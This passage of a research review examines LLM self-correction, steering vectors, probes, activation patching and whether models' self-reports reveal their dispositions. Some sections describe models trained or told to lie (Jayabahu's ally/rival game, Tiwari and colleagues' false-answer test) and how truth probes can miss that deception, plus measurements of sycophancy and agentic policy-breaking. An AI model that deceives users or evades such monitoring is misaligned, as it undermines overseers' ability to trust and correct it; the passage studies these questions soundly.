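| Llama, trivial | 13.6% | 48.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 79.7% |
| Llama, grade-school | 1.9% | 25.8% | 0.0% | 1.9% | 65.2% |
| Llama, harder | 2.0% | 13.4% | 0.7% | 2.2% | 18.1% |
| Qwen, trivial | 55.9% | 63.3% | 64.3% | 59.8% | 68.2% |
| Qwen, grade-school | 19.0% | 31.4% | 16.3% | 19.1% | 89.5% |
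| Qwen, harder | 14.1% | 20.5% | 10.0% | 14.5% | 57.6% |

Subtracting the role direction clearly beat both controls in five of the six rows. The exception was Qwen on the trivial questions, where all three interventions did about equally well. Tsui notes that Qwen's blind spot there was only 18%, which left little room for improvement. The random direction wasn't always harmless, since it eliminated Llama's few corrections of trivial errors.

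This is good causal evidence, and the transfer between datasets strengthens it. But Tsui goes too far in attributing the blind spot to "a single direction" that gates correction. In the five successful rows, steering closed between 15% and 71% of the gap between the two positions. Stronger steering raised Qwen's accuracy on the grade-school problems further, to 60.8%, but Llama's accuracy on the trivial questions fell back to 27.3%.

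At that higher strength, Llama sometimes wrote the marker that opens a new assistant turn before it corrected the error, as if a user had just finished speaking. So the direction may represent that a reply is due at least as much as it represents who made the mistake. Tsui therefore makes claims about conversational role, not authorship.

#### What "Wait" does

Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without training or steering. On the grade-school problems, it raised the models' average accuracy from 18.3% to 79.6%. Moving the error to the user's message instead gave 88.1%, while adding "But" or "However" after the error gave about 61% and 60%, respectively.

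Tsui then measured how far "Wait" moves the activation along the role direction, in the same units as steering strength. It moved Llama by 0.09 and Qwen by 0.01, compared with the strength of 3 used in the table above. At layer 13, at least, the word barely changes the model's representation of conversational role, so there must be a second route to correction. Tsui suspects that models learn to associate such words with re-evaluation, which would fit Kou and colleagues' finding that models pick up "wait" from their training text.

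Part of the effect may have a simpler explanation. "Wait" also stops the model from ending its turn, and any word that kept it writing might help. Chang, Lee and Wu (2025), in *Unveiling the Latent Directions of Reflection in Large Language Models*, gave two small models without reasoning training a maths problem with a flawed solution, then compared the effects of adding each of three kinds of token.

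| What came after the flawed solution | Qwen2.5-3B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| "Answer", "Result" or "Output" | 5.1% | 14.7% |
| A neutral token, such as "#" | 29.5% | 33.5% |
| "Wait", "Alternatively" or "Check" | 39.7% | 58.6% |

A neutral token produced about 70% of the improvement between the first row and the last in Qwen, and about 43% in Gemma. The reflective words do add something, but much of the correction happens when a model is simply allowed to continue. The first row differs slightly from Tsui's starting point, because a word like "Answer" prompts the model to stop reasoning. Tsui's experiment would need its own neutral token to separate the two effects.

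Chang and colleagues also built steering vectors from these differences. Steering towards reflection raised accuracy, though by less than writing a reflective word did, and steering away from it lowered accuracy by more. They infer that reflection is easier to suppress than to induce. This may be true, but accuracy is also easier to lower than to raise, and a badly chosen vector will lower it for reasons unrelated to reflection. The evidence that the vectors can help find new trigger words is more persuasive. In Gemma, one of the closest matches was "Oops", which reached 70.3%, compared with 58.7% for "Wait".

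#### What training does

Ordinary training data for assistants contains very few corrections. In all five such datasets that Tsui examined, the median example has no words like "wait" or "however", while the median examples in two large collections of reasoning traces have 30 and 170. When Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces, the model's self-correction blind spot shrank by 76.0% on average.

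More than 98% of the traces weren't about mathematics, yet the model became much better at correcting mathematical errors in its own replies. On the grade-school problems, its accuracy rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. When the error was in the user's message, its accuracy fell from 65.2% to 55.6%. That fall makes the blind spot look somewhat smaller than it otherwise would, but it also makes it unlikely that the model simply learned more mathematics. The model seems to have learned from the traces to apply what it already knew to its own text.

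### Errors that models really make

Nearly all of these results concern errors that researchers inserted. Tsui also collected errors that Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen models had made themselves and left uncorrected, and presented them in the user's message. The models caught only 4.3–10.8% of these errors, depending on the model and dataset, and some of those successes may have been lucky second attempts.

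For the other 90% or so, the experiment can't distinguish a model that lacks the knowledge from one that fails to use it. Missing knowledge is the more likely explanation for many of them, because a model that could easily see an error would less often have made it. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) similarly hypothesises that a strong model's remaining errors are deeper and harder to fix, which would explain why two weaker models corrected their own errors 1.6–1.7 times as often as a stronger one. The 64.5% figure therefore measures what happens with planted errors, and Tsui warns against reading it as an estimate of how often models fail in use.

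The position of the error also matters. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025), each model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution, another model inserted a mistake, and the first model then continued. The solution was still unfinished, so stopping wasn't a natural option. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K.

| Model | No inserted error | Error in its own text | Error in another model's text |
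|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% | 8.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 46.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% | 39.0% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% | 24.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4% | 89.3% | 87.0% |

The two large models without reasoning training recovered from a substantial share of the errors without being prompted to reconsider. In one case, Llama calculated overtime pay at 1.5 times the normal rate, then wrote that the problem specified 1.2 times and redid the calculation. Such an error is fairly easy to catch because it contradicts the question, and Silver and colleagues acknowledge that their inserted errors may have made the task artificially simple.

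QwQ corrected most errors in text that it had begun itself, but when another model had written the beginning, it did worse than either of the large ordinary models. R1 did not have this difficulty. QwQ took up its usual self-questioning manner only if the text so far was in a suitable style, so an error alone isn't enough to trigger a correction in QwQ; the preceding text also has to resemble QwQ's own writing.

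### One disposition or several parts

Tsui divides self-correction into three factors: knowledge of the right answer, attribution of the error to a speaker, and a trigger such as "Wait". The evidence for treating these as separate is fairly strong. Subtracting the role direction produces corrections without adding any words to the text, and "Wait" produces them while hardly moving the activation along that direction. Neither should help with an error that the model can't recognise. Attribution is the least certain of the three factors, because it may mostly reflect whose turn it is to speak.

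Self-correction probably has more than one trigger. Ward and colleagues' direction induces backtracking but is often present without it, and uncertainty may contribute separately. A written word isn't always necessary, since Cui and Ye's model abandoned answers before producing any text. These findings favour the view that a disposition needn't have a single internal counterpart, at least for self-correction as a whole. Individual parts of the process may still correspond to directions.

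The blind spot could be described as a masked disposition, with the model's own role suppressing self-correction as packing material keeps a fragile glass from breaking. The best evidence for this is Qwen3, which runs in a reasoning mode and an ordinary mode with the same weights. Averaged over Tsui's three datasets, Qwen3-14B corrected 84.3% of the errors in its own replies in reasoning mode and 11.7% in ordinary mode. Adding "Wait" in ordinary mode raised the rate to 86.8%. The tendency was therefore already in the weights, and a change in prompt format was enough to hide it.

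Llama-3.1-8B differs from a fragile glass protected by packing material. The packing is separate from the glass, whereas the representation of conversational role is part of how Llama normally works. Whether Llama corrects itself depends on how it handles errors in its own text, and it corrected only 1.9% of them on the grade-school problems. Before Tsui's fine-tuning, it had seen little text in which a speaker makes a mistake and then repairs it, so there is no reason to suppose that it had acquired a tendency to correct itself which something then blocked. It was able to correct many of these errors but was not disposed to do so in its own text.

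## Whether a model uses what a probe can read

Suppose that a probe on a model's activations can identify with 95% accuracy whether the sum the model has just written is wrong. This doesn't show that the model knows about its errors and fails to act when it leaves one uncorrected. The probe is a separate classifier, and it may have learned to spot wrong sums by itself. It may be detecting something that tends to accompany errors, such as long numbers. Or the activations may carry information about the error that the model's later computations don't use.

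### What the probe has learned for itself

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn on its own. Their probes labelled the part of speech of each word from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same set of 45, so that "dog" might always count as a preposition, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels. ELMo has no reason to encode arbitrary labels, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. They call this a control task, and define selectivity as

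$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 97.3 − 92.8 = 4.5 |

The two probes perform about equally well on the real task. But the network does nearly as well on meaningless labels, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about what ELMo encodes.

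Control tasks also have problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task gives a word the same label in every sentence, even though a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb, and that this favours a probe that only memorises. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether accuracy on a control task measures the probe alone. Activations identify the word, which helps any probe memorise the word's label.

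A good control therefore has to match any cue the probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which states from a chain of reasoning will help when transplanted into another run. Earlier states help more often, so a probe could score well by recognising only a state's position. The paper's control shuffles the labels among states at the same position, and all 50 main probes score better than this control.

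### What else goes with the label

Even a selective probe may be detecting the wrong thing, as the SAE "reasoning features" did when they responded to words like "wait". *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B on 400 patient vignettes, 144 of which described a hazard needing urgent attention. A linear probe on the model separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. (AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) Qwen's written answers flagged only 45% of the hazards. The paper calls the 53-percentage-point difference between these two figures a gap between knowledge and action.

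I think this number is much too large. It comes from subtracting a detection rate from an AUROC, which measures ranking and isn't on the same scale. The detection rate also came from a keyword search that missed advice such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider", and a better search raised it from 45% to 73%.

The probe's AUROC of 0.982 may also partly reflect where the vignettes came from. Physicians wrote half of them, and the other half were real messages from patients. The physicians' half contained 132 of the 144 hazards, while the patients' half contained 188 of the 256 harmless cases. A probe that detected only a vignette's source would reach an AUROC of about 0.83. Scoring the probe separately on each half would show how well it detects hazards when all the vignettes come from the same source.

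A confound is harder to notice when two labels agree on every training example. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) built a game in which a prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite one. With an ally, the true bit and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained on those conversations could be tracking either.

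Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. A truth probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. This means it ranked almost every pair backwards, as it would if it tracked the answer the model was required to give. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so they clearly still contained the truth. That probe had about twice as many examples, though, and may only have been reading a copy of the truth from the prompt.

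Testing the probe on new conversations with allies wouldn't have exposed the problem. Jayabahu compared a probe trained under one system prompt with one trained under another, both in Llama-3.1-8B. Both scored perfectly on allies under the second prompt, but they scored 0.986 and 0.080 on the same rivals.

A probe for self-correction could fail in the same way. If the model repairs every error in the probe's training examples, "this step is wrong" and "the model is about to fix this step" label the same steps. The two labels differ only on errors that the model doesn't fix, which are the ones a researcher would most like to understand.

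### Taking the information away

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed what a probe could read from a model's activations to test directly whether the model used it. They studied BERT, which predicts words from the text on both sides. They trained a linear probe for a grammatical property, projected its directions out of the activations, and repeated this with new probes trained on what was left, until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label. Then they had BERT predict words from the edited activations. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

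| Property removed | Probe's accuracy before removal | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

With nothing removed, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly. Accuracy was this high because the input included the word itself. When the researchers hid the word, accuracy started lower but the results followed the same pattern. BERT evidently uses part-of-speech information, since removing it lowered accuracy far more than removing random directions did. A probe could also read where phrases start (always guessing the more common label would be right 59% of the time), but removing that information did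 not lower BERT's accuracy.

Elazar and colleagues conclude that BERT also uses grammatical relations. This is doubtful, because removing 738 random directions as a control did nearly as much damage as removing the information about those relations. The result for phrases is also limited, because the researchers edited the final layer and suggest that BERT may already have used the information in an earlier one.

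#### A truth probe taken apart

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested which parts of a probe's direction affect the model's answers. They told Gemma-2-9B to give false answers to true-or-false questions and took a truth probe with an AUROC of 0.98. They ranked the 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder by how closely each aligned with the probe's direction, and again by how sensitive Gemma's choice between "True" and "False" was to a small change in each. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings, where chance would give 2 or 3.

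The team then ablated 16 features at a time. Removing features that were high in both rankings flipped 13% of Gemma's answers, compared with 6% for features high only in the probe's ranking and 1% for random features. The order stayed the same when the team chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, although the first two figures were closer, at 12% and 9%.

Gemma did depend on the probe's direction, although these results seem to show that the probe mostly reads things the model doesn't use. Removing the whole direction flipped 18% of the answers. Removing just 16 features also flipped 18% when the team chose them by how much they contributed to the probe's score on real activations. A feature can align closely with the probe and still contribute little because it is rarely active. The paper therefore shows that a probe's weights alone are a poor guide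 to what the model uses, which is a weaker claim than the one in its title.

The ablations also did not make Gemma honest. Of the 90 answers that flipped in one test, 86 went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The features influence which word Gemma chooses, but this doesn't show that they control a disposition to deceive.

### When steering changes nothing

A property can also be easy to read and hard to steer. Yap, for example, could probe for willingness to take risks but could not induce it. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), probes predicted whether a model would acknowledge a cue in its prompt. Across four kinds of cue, the probes' accuracy was unrelated to how well steering worked.

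Walsh and Barkett's experiment on betting is the most direct example. They used the finding that people tend to gamble differently after a settled loss than after one that is still only on paper. They wrote 756 pairs of prompts differing in this respect and computed a difference-of-means direction at layer 18 of Gemma 3 4B. In 91% of new pairs, the prompt with the settled outcome had the higher projection onto this direction.

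They then steered Gemma while it chose a bet of between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs. Steering towards "settled" raised the average bet by 7 to 15 francs, depending on the strength, but steering towards "open" also raised it, by 12 francs. The median change was zero in every case. Without steering, the difference in projection between the two prompts in a pair barely predicted the difference in their bets (r = 0.07).

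A null result like this means little unless the intervention could have worked. Walsh and Barkett therefore used a slightly different version of the direction to steer Gemma while it labelled each outcome as settled or open. The share it called settled rose only from 14% to 20%. If steering hardly changes how Gemma classifies the outcome, we shouldn't expect it to change the bet. Gemma may still use the distinction through another layer or direction. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) describes concepts that were present at a layer but couldn't be steered there, because their directions weren't yet aligned with the model's output.

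*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) shows how to handle such a failure. As a simple check set before the experiment, the researchers required their steering to change the model's answer at the point where the model gives it. The steering changed none of 400 answers, so they called the result uninterpretable and drew no causal conclusion either way.

The triage study needed this kind of check. Basu and colleagues tried to make models catch the hazards they had missed while still catching the rest.

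| Method | Model | Missed hazards fixed | Correct detections disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting hazard concepts to zero | Steerling-8B | 20% | 53% |
| Setting random concepts to zero | Steerling-8B | 31% | 62% |
| Raising SAE features linked to hazards | Qwen 2.5 7B | 0% | 0% |
| Steering from "missed" towards "caught" | Qwen 2.5 7B | 24% | 6% |

The first method, tested on Steerling, did no better than random interference. Steerling is built to pass its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts. The 0.982 probe was on a different model, Qwen, so this result isn't evidence that a model failed to use what that probe could read. Oddly, the best results came from suppressing concepts associated with hazards.

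In Qwen, adjusting the SAE features changed no detections. The paper suggests that later layers compensated. But adjusting random features changed nothing either, so the intervention may have been too weak to test whether the model uses the SAE features.

Steering Qwen from "missed" towards "caught" gives some evidence that the model uses what the probe reads. At half the strength shown in the table, this steering fixed ten more cases than it disrupted, while steering in a random direction disrupted six more than it fixed. The team ran out of computing time before trying a random direction at full strength.

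### When steering works

Successful steering shows that a direction can change a model's behaviour, but not that the model normally uses that direction to produce it. Steering may produce the behaviour through a different mechanism.

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) compares steering with what happens naturally in a model. The researchers gave Llama ten English words with their Spanish translations and asked it to translate an eleventh. In a second version, they shuffled the translations so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. A steering vector built from the unshuffled prompts made Llama translate correctly even when it was given the shuffled ones. They repeated the experiment with Qwen, using the past tense of verbs.

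They also measured how much that layer's activation at the last prompt token differed between intact and shuffled prompts. The steering vector was 26 times as long as this difference in Llama and 77 times as long in Qwen. In the table, 0 means no improvement over the shuffled prompt, and 1 means as much improvement as copying in the intact prompt's activations at that layer and every later one gives.

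| Intervention at one layer | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector, full length | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| Steering vector, cut to the natural length | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| The model's own activation from the intact prompt | −0.02 | 0.01 |
| Other directions, as long as the full steering vector | −0.32 to 0.09 | 0.18 to 0.67 |

At its natural size, the vector had almost no effect, and the same was true of the activation the model itself produces when it performs the task, so the full-length vector must work in some other way. In Llama, at least, the direction mattered. In Qwen, three other directions worked slightly better than the steering vector. Two came from the same task, so their success isn't surprising, but the third came from a different one. A random direction had about a third of the steering vector's effect.

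The study covers one task and one layer per model, which Shih and colleagues chose because steering worked well there. The models may also carry out the task through activations at other tokens. Still, the results suggest that the length of a typical activation, which Jalal-Kamali and Sofroniew's team used, is a poor standard for judging steering strength. Even a steering vector a twentieth of that length could be many times larger than the difference in activations between occasions when the model shows the behaviour and occasions when it doesn't.

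Large changes to a model's activations can put it into states that no ordinary text would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that several common methods do this, including changes along a difference of means and reconstruction with sparse autoencoders. This is harmless for many purposes if later layers ignore the unusual part of the activations, but misleading if it activates a normally inactive pathway that happens to produce the expected behaviour. The path of the change matters as well as its size. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), moving activations in a straight line produced outputs unlike the model's normal ones, while moving them along the curve on which they naturally lie did not.

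*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) reports that the standard kind of steering vector pushes behaviour the wrong way on many inputs. Averages can hide this, because a vector that makes a model check its work more often overall might still make it check less often on some problems.

#### Steering that changes what the model works from

Shih and colleagues also describe an intervention that gives much better evidence that a model uses what a probe can read. They fine-tuned a model to follow a series of moves and write down the state after each one. They then edited the activation at one of these written states to represent a different state, without changing the text. If the model worked from the edited state, it should apply the next move to that state, whereas if the edit merely pushed a new answer into the model, the answer should be the same whatever the next move was.

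Suppose, for example, that a model has written 75 and a researcher changes its internal record to 85. If the model uses that record, it should write 95 when next told to add 10, or 170 when told to double the number. In the real experiment, the next state followed from the edited one in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% after random edits. When the researchers changed the next move, the result changed to match. However, they had trained the model to write out its states, so the experiment illustrates this kind of evidence without showing how often it could be found in ordinary models.

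### The dispute over patching

In activation patching, researchers replace part of the activation from one run with the corresponding part from another. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that patching along a single direction can mislead, although patching seems safer than steering because the replacement value comes from the model itself.

Take an activation with two numbers. The first is 1 when the correct answer is "Mary" and −1 when it is "John", but no later layer reads it. Later layers do read the second number, and would answer "Mary" if it were 1, but it is 0 on every ordinary prompt. Neither number explains how the model chooses a name. Now patch a "John" prompt, (−1, 0), with a "Mary" prompt, (1, 0), along the diagonal direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$:

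$$(-1, 0) + \big[(1,0)\cdot v - (-1,0)\cdot v\big]\,v = (-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).$$

The second number is now 1 and the model answers "Mary". The patch used the difference in the first number to switch on the second, although it appears to have found where the model stores the name.

Makelov and colleagues report the same effect in GPT-2, in a layer that earlier work had found to contribute very little to the task. They call it an interpretability illusion. They don't reject patching, and they show a case in which a direction did represent the right information. They confirmed this by tracing how the model used the direction. They argue that patching the residual stream is less prone to the problem.

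In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". Makelov's team detects an illusion by removing the part of a direction that later layers ignore and checking whether the patch loses its effect. Wu's team applies this test to a toy network from the original paper, using the direction agreed to be correct. Patching along it changes the output from 1 to 5, but only to 1.8 once the ignored part is removed, so even the correct explanation counts as an illusion under this test. Wu's team also considers the evidence from GPT-2 weak, because patches in the disputed layers produced the intended name at most 4.2% of the time.

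The criticism of the test is right, and the low success rate is a good reason to doubt that the effect is common in practice. But the critics accept that a patch can work through a part of the network that is otherwise inactive. They regard this as an interesting fact about the network, though it is still a source of error for anyone who wants to know what *normally* produces a behaviour.

### What a positive result licenses

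*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims about models by the evidence they need, with refusal as its example. Finding that activations predict refusal supports a claim about correlation. Changing the activations and seeing refusal change supports a causal claim, but only for the prompts and the kind of change tested. The table extends this example to the tests in this section.

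| Positive result | What it licenses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A probe predicts refusal on new prompts | Something that goes with refusal is decodable at this layer | Whether it is refusal, the topic or the wording |
| The probe also beats a suitable control and works where refusal and its usual cues come apart | The activations carry information about refusal itself | Whether the model uses it |
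| Removing the direction reduces refusals more than removing random ones | Refusal on these prompts depends on something in that direction | Whether the direction also carries other properties |
| Steering causes refusals, and other directions of the same length don't | The direction can control refusal | Whether the model normally refuses this way |
| Patching in a value from another run changes refusal | The patched part can affect refusal | Whether the effect used a normally inactive pathway |
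| Editing a state changes later steps as its supposed meaning predicts | Later computation uses the state in that role | Whether it does so in other contexts |

A claim about one particular conversation needs evidence from that conversation. If a jailbreak succeeded, researchers can rerun it with an altered activation to see whether the model would have refused. Joshi and colleagues point out that a refusal in the rerun shows that the change would have prevented that failure, but doesn't by itself show that it would prevent others.

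## Whether a model's description of its own dispositions is evidence

Someone who asks a chatbot about its habits may be told that it tends to question its first answers, or that a reflective process inside it weighs each claim. Such a statement can come from three sources.

1. The training text. It contains many descriptions of how AI systems and people think, and a model can adapt them to itself. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, discuss a model's account of the process behind its own "creative" writing, and argue that it isn't a valid example of introspection.
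2. The model's visible output. A model that has written "Wait" five times in a conversation can read those words and infer that it often questions itself. So can the user.
3. The model's internal state. Whatever produces the behaviour may also influence the description, without going through any text.

Only the third source would give a user more information about the model's internals than an outside observer could work out. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, by Song, Lederman and colleagues, makes this part of its definition, counting a process as introspection only if it gives information about internal states more reliably than any process available to a third party that uses as much computation or less.

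Much of what models say about themselves seems to come from text about earlier AI systems, which Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don't know who they are*, suggests shapes their ideas about themselves more than their own behaviour does. Recent Claude and OpenAI models, asked which model they were without a system prompt to tell them, named the right family but not the right version. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Haiku 5.5, which belongs to a smaller and weaker line, gave similar estimates of their own abilities. Letting models test themselves with code and web access barely changed their estimates. These estimates are better evidence of poor self-knowledge than the version errors are, because a model can't be expected to find its version number by introspection, just as people can't find their date of birth that way.

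### Describing a habit that training never named

In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues excluded the first two sources. They fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour without naming it, then asked the models about themselves in a fresh conversation. No text about AI could have mentioned the new behaviour, and the conversation contained no examples of it. The models could sometimes describe what they had learned.

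*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated the three set-ups with open-weight models. One model learned to prefer gambles to smaller, certain rewards, and another learned to write insecure code. The third learned a game in which it had to get the other player to say a secret word, "ring" or "spring", without saying it first. The researchers asked the models questions such as "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" and counted the answers that matched the training.

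| Learned behaviour | Fine-tuning at every layer | Minimal fine-tuning at one layer | One steering vector, no fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Insecure code | 82% | 85% | 76% |
| Secret word "ring" | 72% | 66% | 64% |
| Secret word "spring" | 68% | 56% | 53% |

For the last column, the team compared activations before and after the minimal fine-tuning and took the direction in which they had changed most. Adding this vector to the original model produced most of the same self-descriptions. A vector from the other behaviour (risk instead of code, or the reverse) produced matching answers only 10–22% of the time.

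So the descriptions do depend on a compact internal change, but the model may not be examining itself. A vector that makes risky options more likely could also make "risk" the more likely answer to "risk or safety?", in which case the answer is another risky choice. Asking the same model what a typical bank customer prefers would help test this. If the answer were again "risk", the model's answer about itself would be weak evidence of self-knowledge.

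*Introspection Adapters* (2026) calls models' ability to describe their own dispositions unreliable without special training, and trains models to report behaviours they have learned. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), faithful self-reports emerged sharply, long after models had learned the decisions. A model could therefore have a disposition that it can't describe for part of its training, so its failure to mention a disposition is weak evidence that it lacks it.

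An earlier paper, *Looking Inward* (2024), trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. They predicted it better than other models trained on the same data could, which the paper takes as evidence of privileged access. In some cases, similarity between models may explain this advantage instead, as it largely did in the tests of judgements about language described in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*.

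### Questionnaires and forecasts

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, studied ordinary traits rather than a single conspicuous habit produced by fine-tuning. They gave 12 assistants questionnaires about personality and self-control, then tested them on tasks that measured risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy. About 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction that studies of people would predict, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

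Telling a model to be agreeable strongly raised its self-reported agreeableness (a coefficient of 3.95) but had no clear effect on its sycophancy (0.03). Self-reports matched behaviour somewhat better in the largest models. For Qwen3-235B, 82% of the links between the two had the expected direction.

These results are less negative than the title suggests. Chance alone would make about 5% of links significant at the usual threshold, so the questionnaires may carry some information, even if that information doesn't mean what it would in humans. The analysis of each model also relied on differences between runs with different prompts and random choices, so it could not have detected a disposition that stayed the same in every run.

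Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, avoid both problems by asking models to forecast their own behaviour. In their sycophancy test, a model estimates, for each school or university subject, how often it would abandon a correct answer when a user objects. For nine evaluations and 12 model set-ups, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, they measure how well the forecasts track the real rates and compare them with forecasts that aren't about the model.

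| Basis of the forecast | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on AI agents in general, given the same description | 0.16 |
| The model on itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model on AI agents in general, given the exact test questions | 0.28 |
| Other models on themselves, averaged | 0.35 |
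| Other models' measured behaviour, averaged | 0.53 |

A model's forecast about itself was no better than its forecast about AI agents in general. This would mean little if all models behaved alike, because then there would be nothing individual to know. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimate how much of the reliable variation is specific to a model:

$$\text{specific share} = 1 - \left(\frac{r}{c}\right)^2.$$

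Here *r* is the correlation between the model's behaviour and the average behaviour of the others, and *c* is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. If *r* is 0.6 and *c* is 0.9, the share is 1 − 0.44 = 0.56. The estimates ranged from about 0.04, for which subjects are hard for a model, to about 0.97, for whether it breaks a policy while acting as an agent.

On the two policy evaluations, models' forecasts about themselves beat their forecasts about agents in general (0.11 against −0.09, and 0.22 against 0.02), which may reflect slight self-knowledge. But the average of other models' answers about themselves did about as well or better (0.24 and 0.21). Averaging gives those answers an advantage because it cancels noise. In a fairer comparison that took each model's answers singly, they fitted its own behaviour only 0.02 better than they fitted other models' behaviour.

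The one consistent effect of asking models about "you" instead of a generic agent was that they estimated the rate of harmful behaviours 0.15 lower. Frontier models predicted the behaviour of AI assistants better than smaller models did, but they were no better at identifying how their own behaviour differed. Fine-tuning a model on records of its own behaviour improved some narrow predictions, but it also changed the behaviour, so the predictions partly described the model as it was before fine-tuning.

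The steering experiments by Kocielnik and colleagues suggest how a model's reports about itself can differ internally from its behaviour. The vectors that changed questionnaire answers about risk were nearly perpendicular to those that changed play in the two games. Each kind of vector kept 92–102% of its effect after the team removed what it shared with the other. Vectors derived from instructions such as "Take maximum risks" changed both answers and play, but only 32% of their effect on play remained after the team removed cues such as a preference for larger quantities.

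The team then added one vector of each kind at once. When the vectors had opposite signs, the models reported one attitude to risk and acted on the other in 69–89% of combinations. So in these four models, reported attitudes and behaviour don't have to agree. Steering can create unnatural states, however, so this result doesn't show how often models contradict themselves in normal use.

Bozoukov's gambling model, by contrast, described itself correctly every time. It was asked about the kind of choice it had been trained to make, whereas Kocielnik's questionnaires covered personality and everyday risks. A model's self-descriptions may be more reliable the closer they are to a specific, trained behaviour.

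### Injecting a known thought

A model's report about its internal state is hard to check when nobody knows what the state is. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) solves this by putting a known state into the model, a method called concept injection. To get a vector for "dust", Lindsey records a Claude model's activation just before it answers "Tell me about dust" and subtracts the average activation for other words. He then tells the model that researchers may inject thoughts into it and asks whether it notices one. He adds the vector on some trials, while the model reads the question and responds, and adds nothing on control trials.

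A trial counts as a success only if the model reports an injection before it mentions the concept, then names the concept correctly. The report must come first because a model could otherwise infer the injection from its own words. In one failed trial, Claude Opus 4.1 denied noticing anything, wrote the word "amphitheaters" where it made no sense, added "wait, that's odd" and changed its answer. The model corrected itself, but a user could also have spotted the misplaced word by reading the sentence.

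At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. It raised no false alarms in 100 control trials, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Injecting the same vectors during unrelated questions that Claude normally answers "no" didn't produce more "yes" answers, so a general bias towards "yes" can't explain the result. Base models succeeded no more often than they raised false alarms, and some Claude variants trained to avoid refusals raised many false alarms.

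Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to testing whether a model knows why it acted. He put the word "bread" into Claude's reply where it didn't belong. Claude called the word an accident when asked about it. When he also injected a "bread" vector into the activations before that reply, Claude said the word was intentional. The text was the same both times, so Claude's answer must have depended on its earlier activations. The second answer was wrong, because Lindsey had written the word. A self-report that draws on an internal state can therefore be misleading if somebody has altered that state.

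#### What the critics object to

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, say a test of introspection must not be passable from clues in the input alone, and must require the model to represent its own representations. They find that models can't reliably tell an internal injection from a manipulation of the input, and conclude that the models are probably detecting that something is unusual, wherever it comes from. In another kind of test, models learned to predict labels derived from their own activations, but classifiers that saw only the input did just as well.

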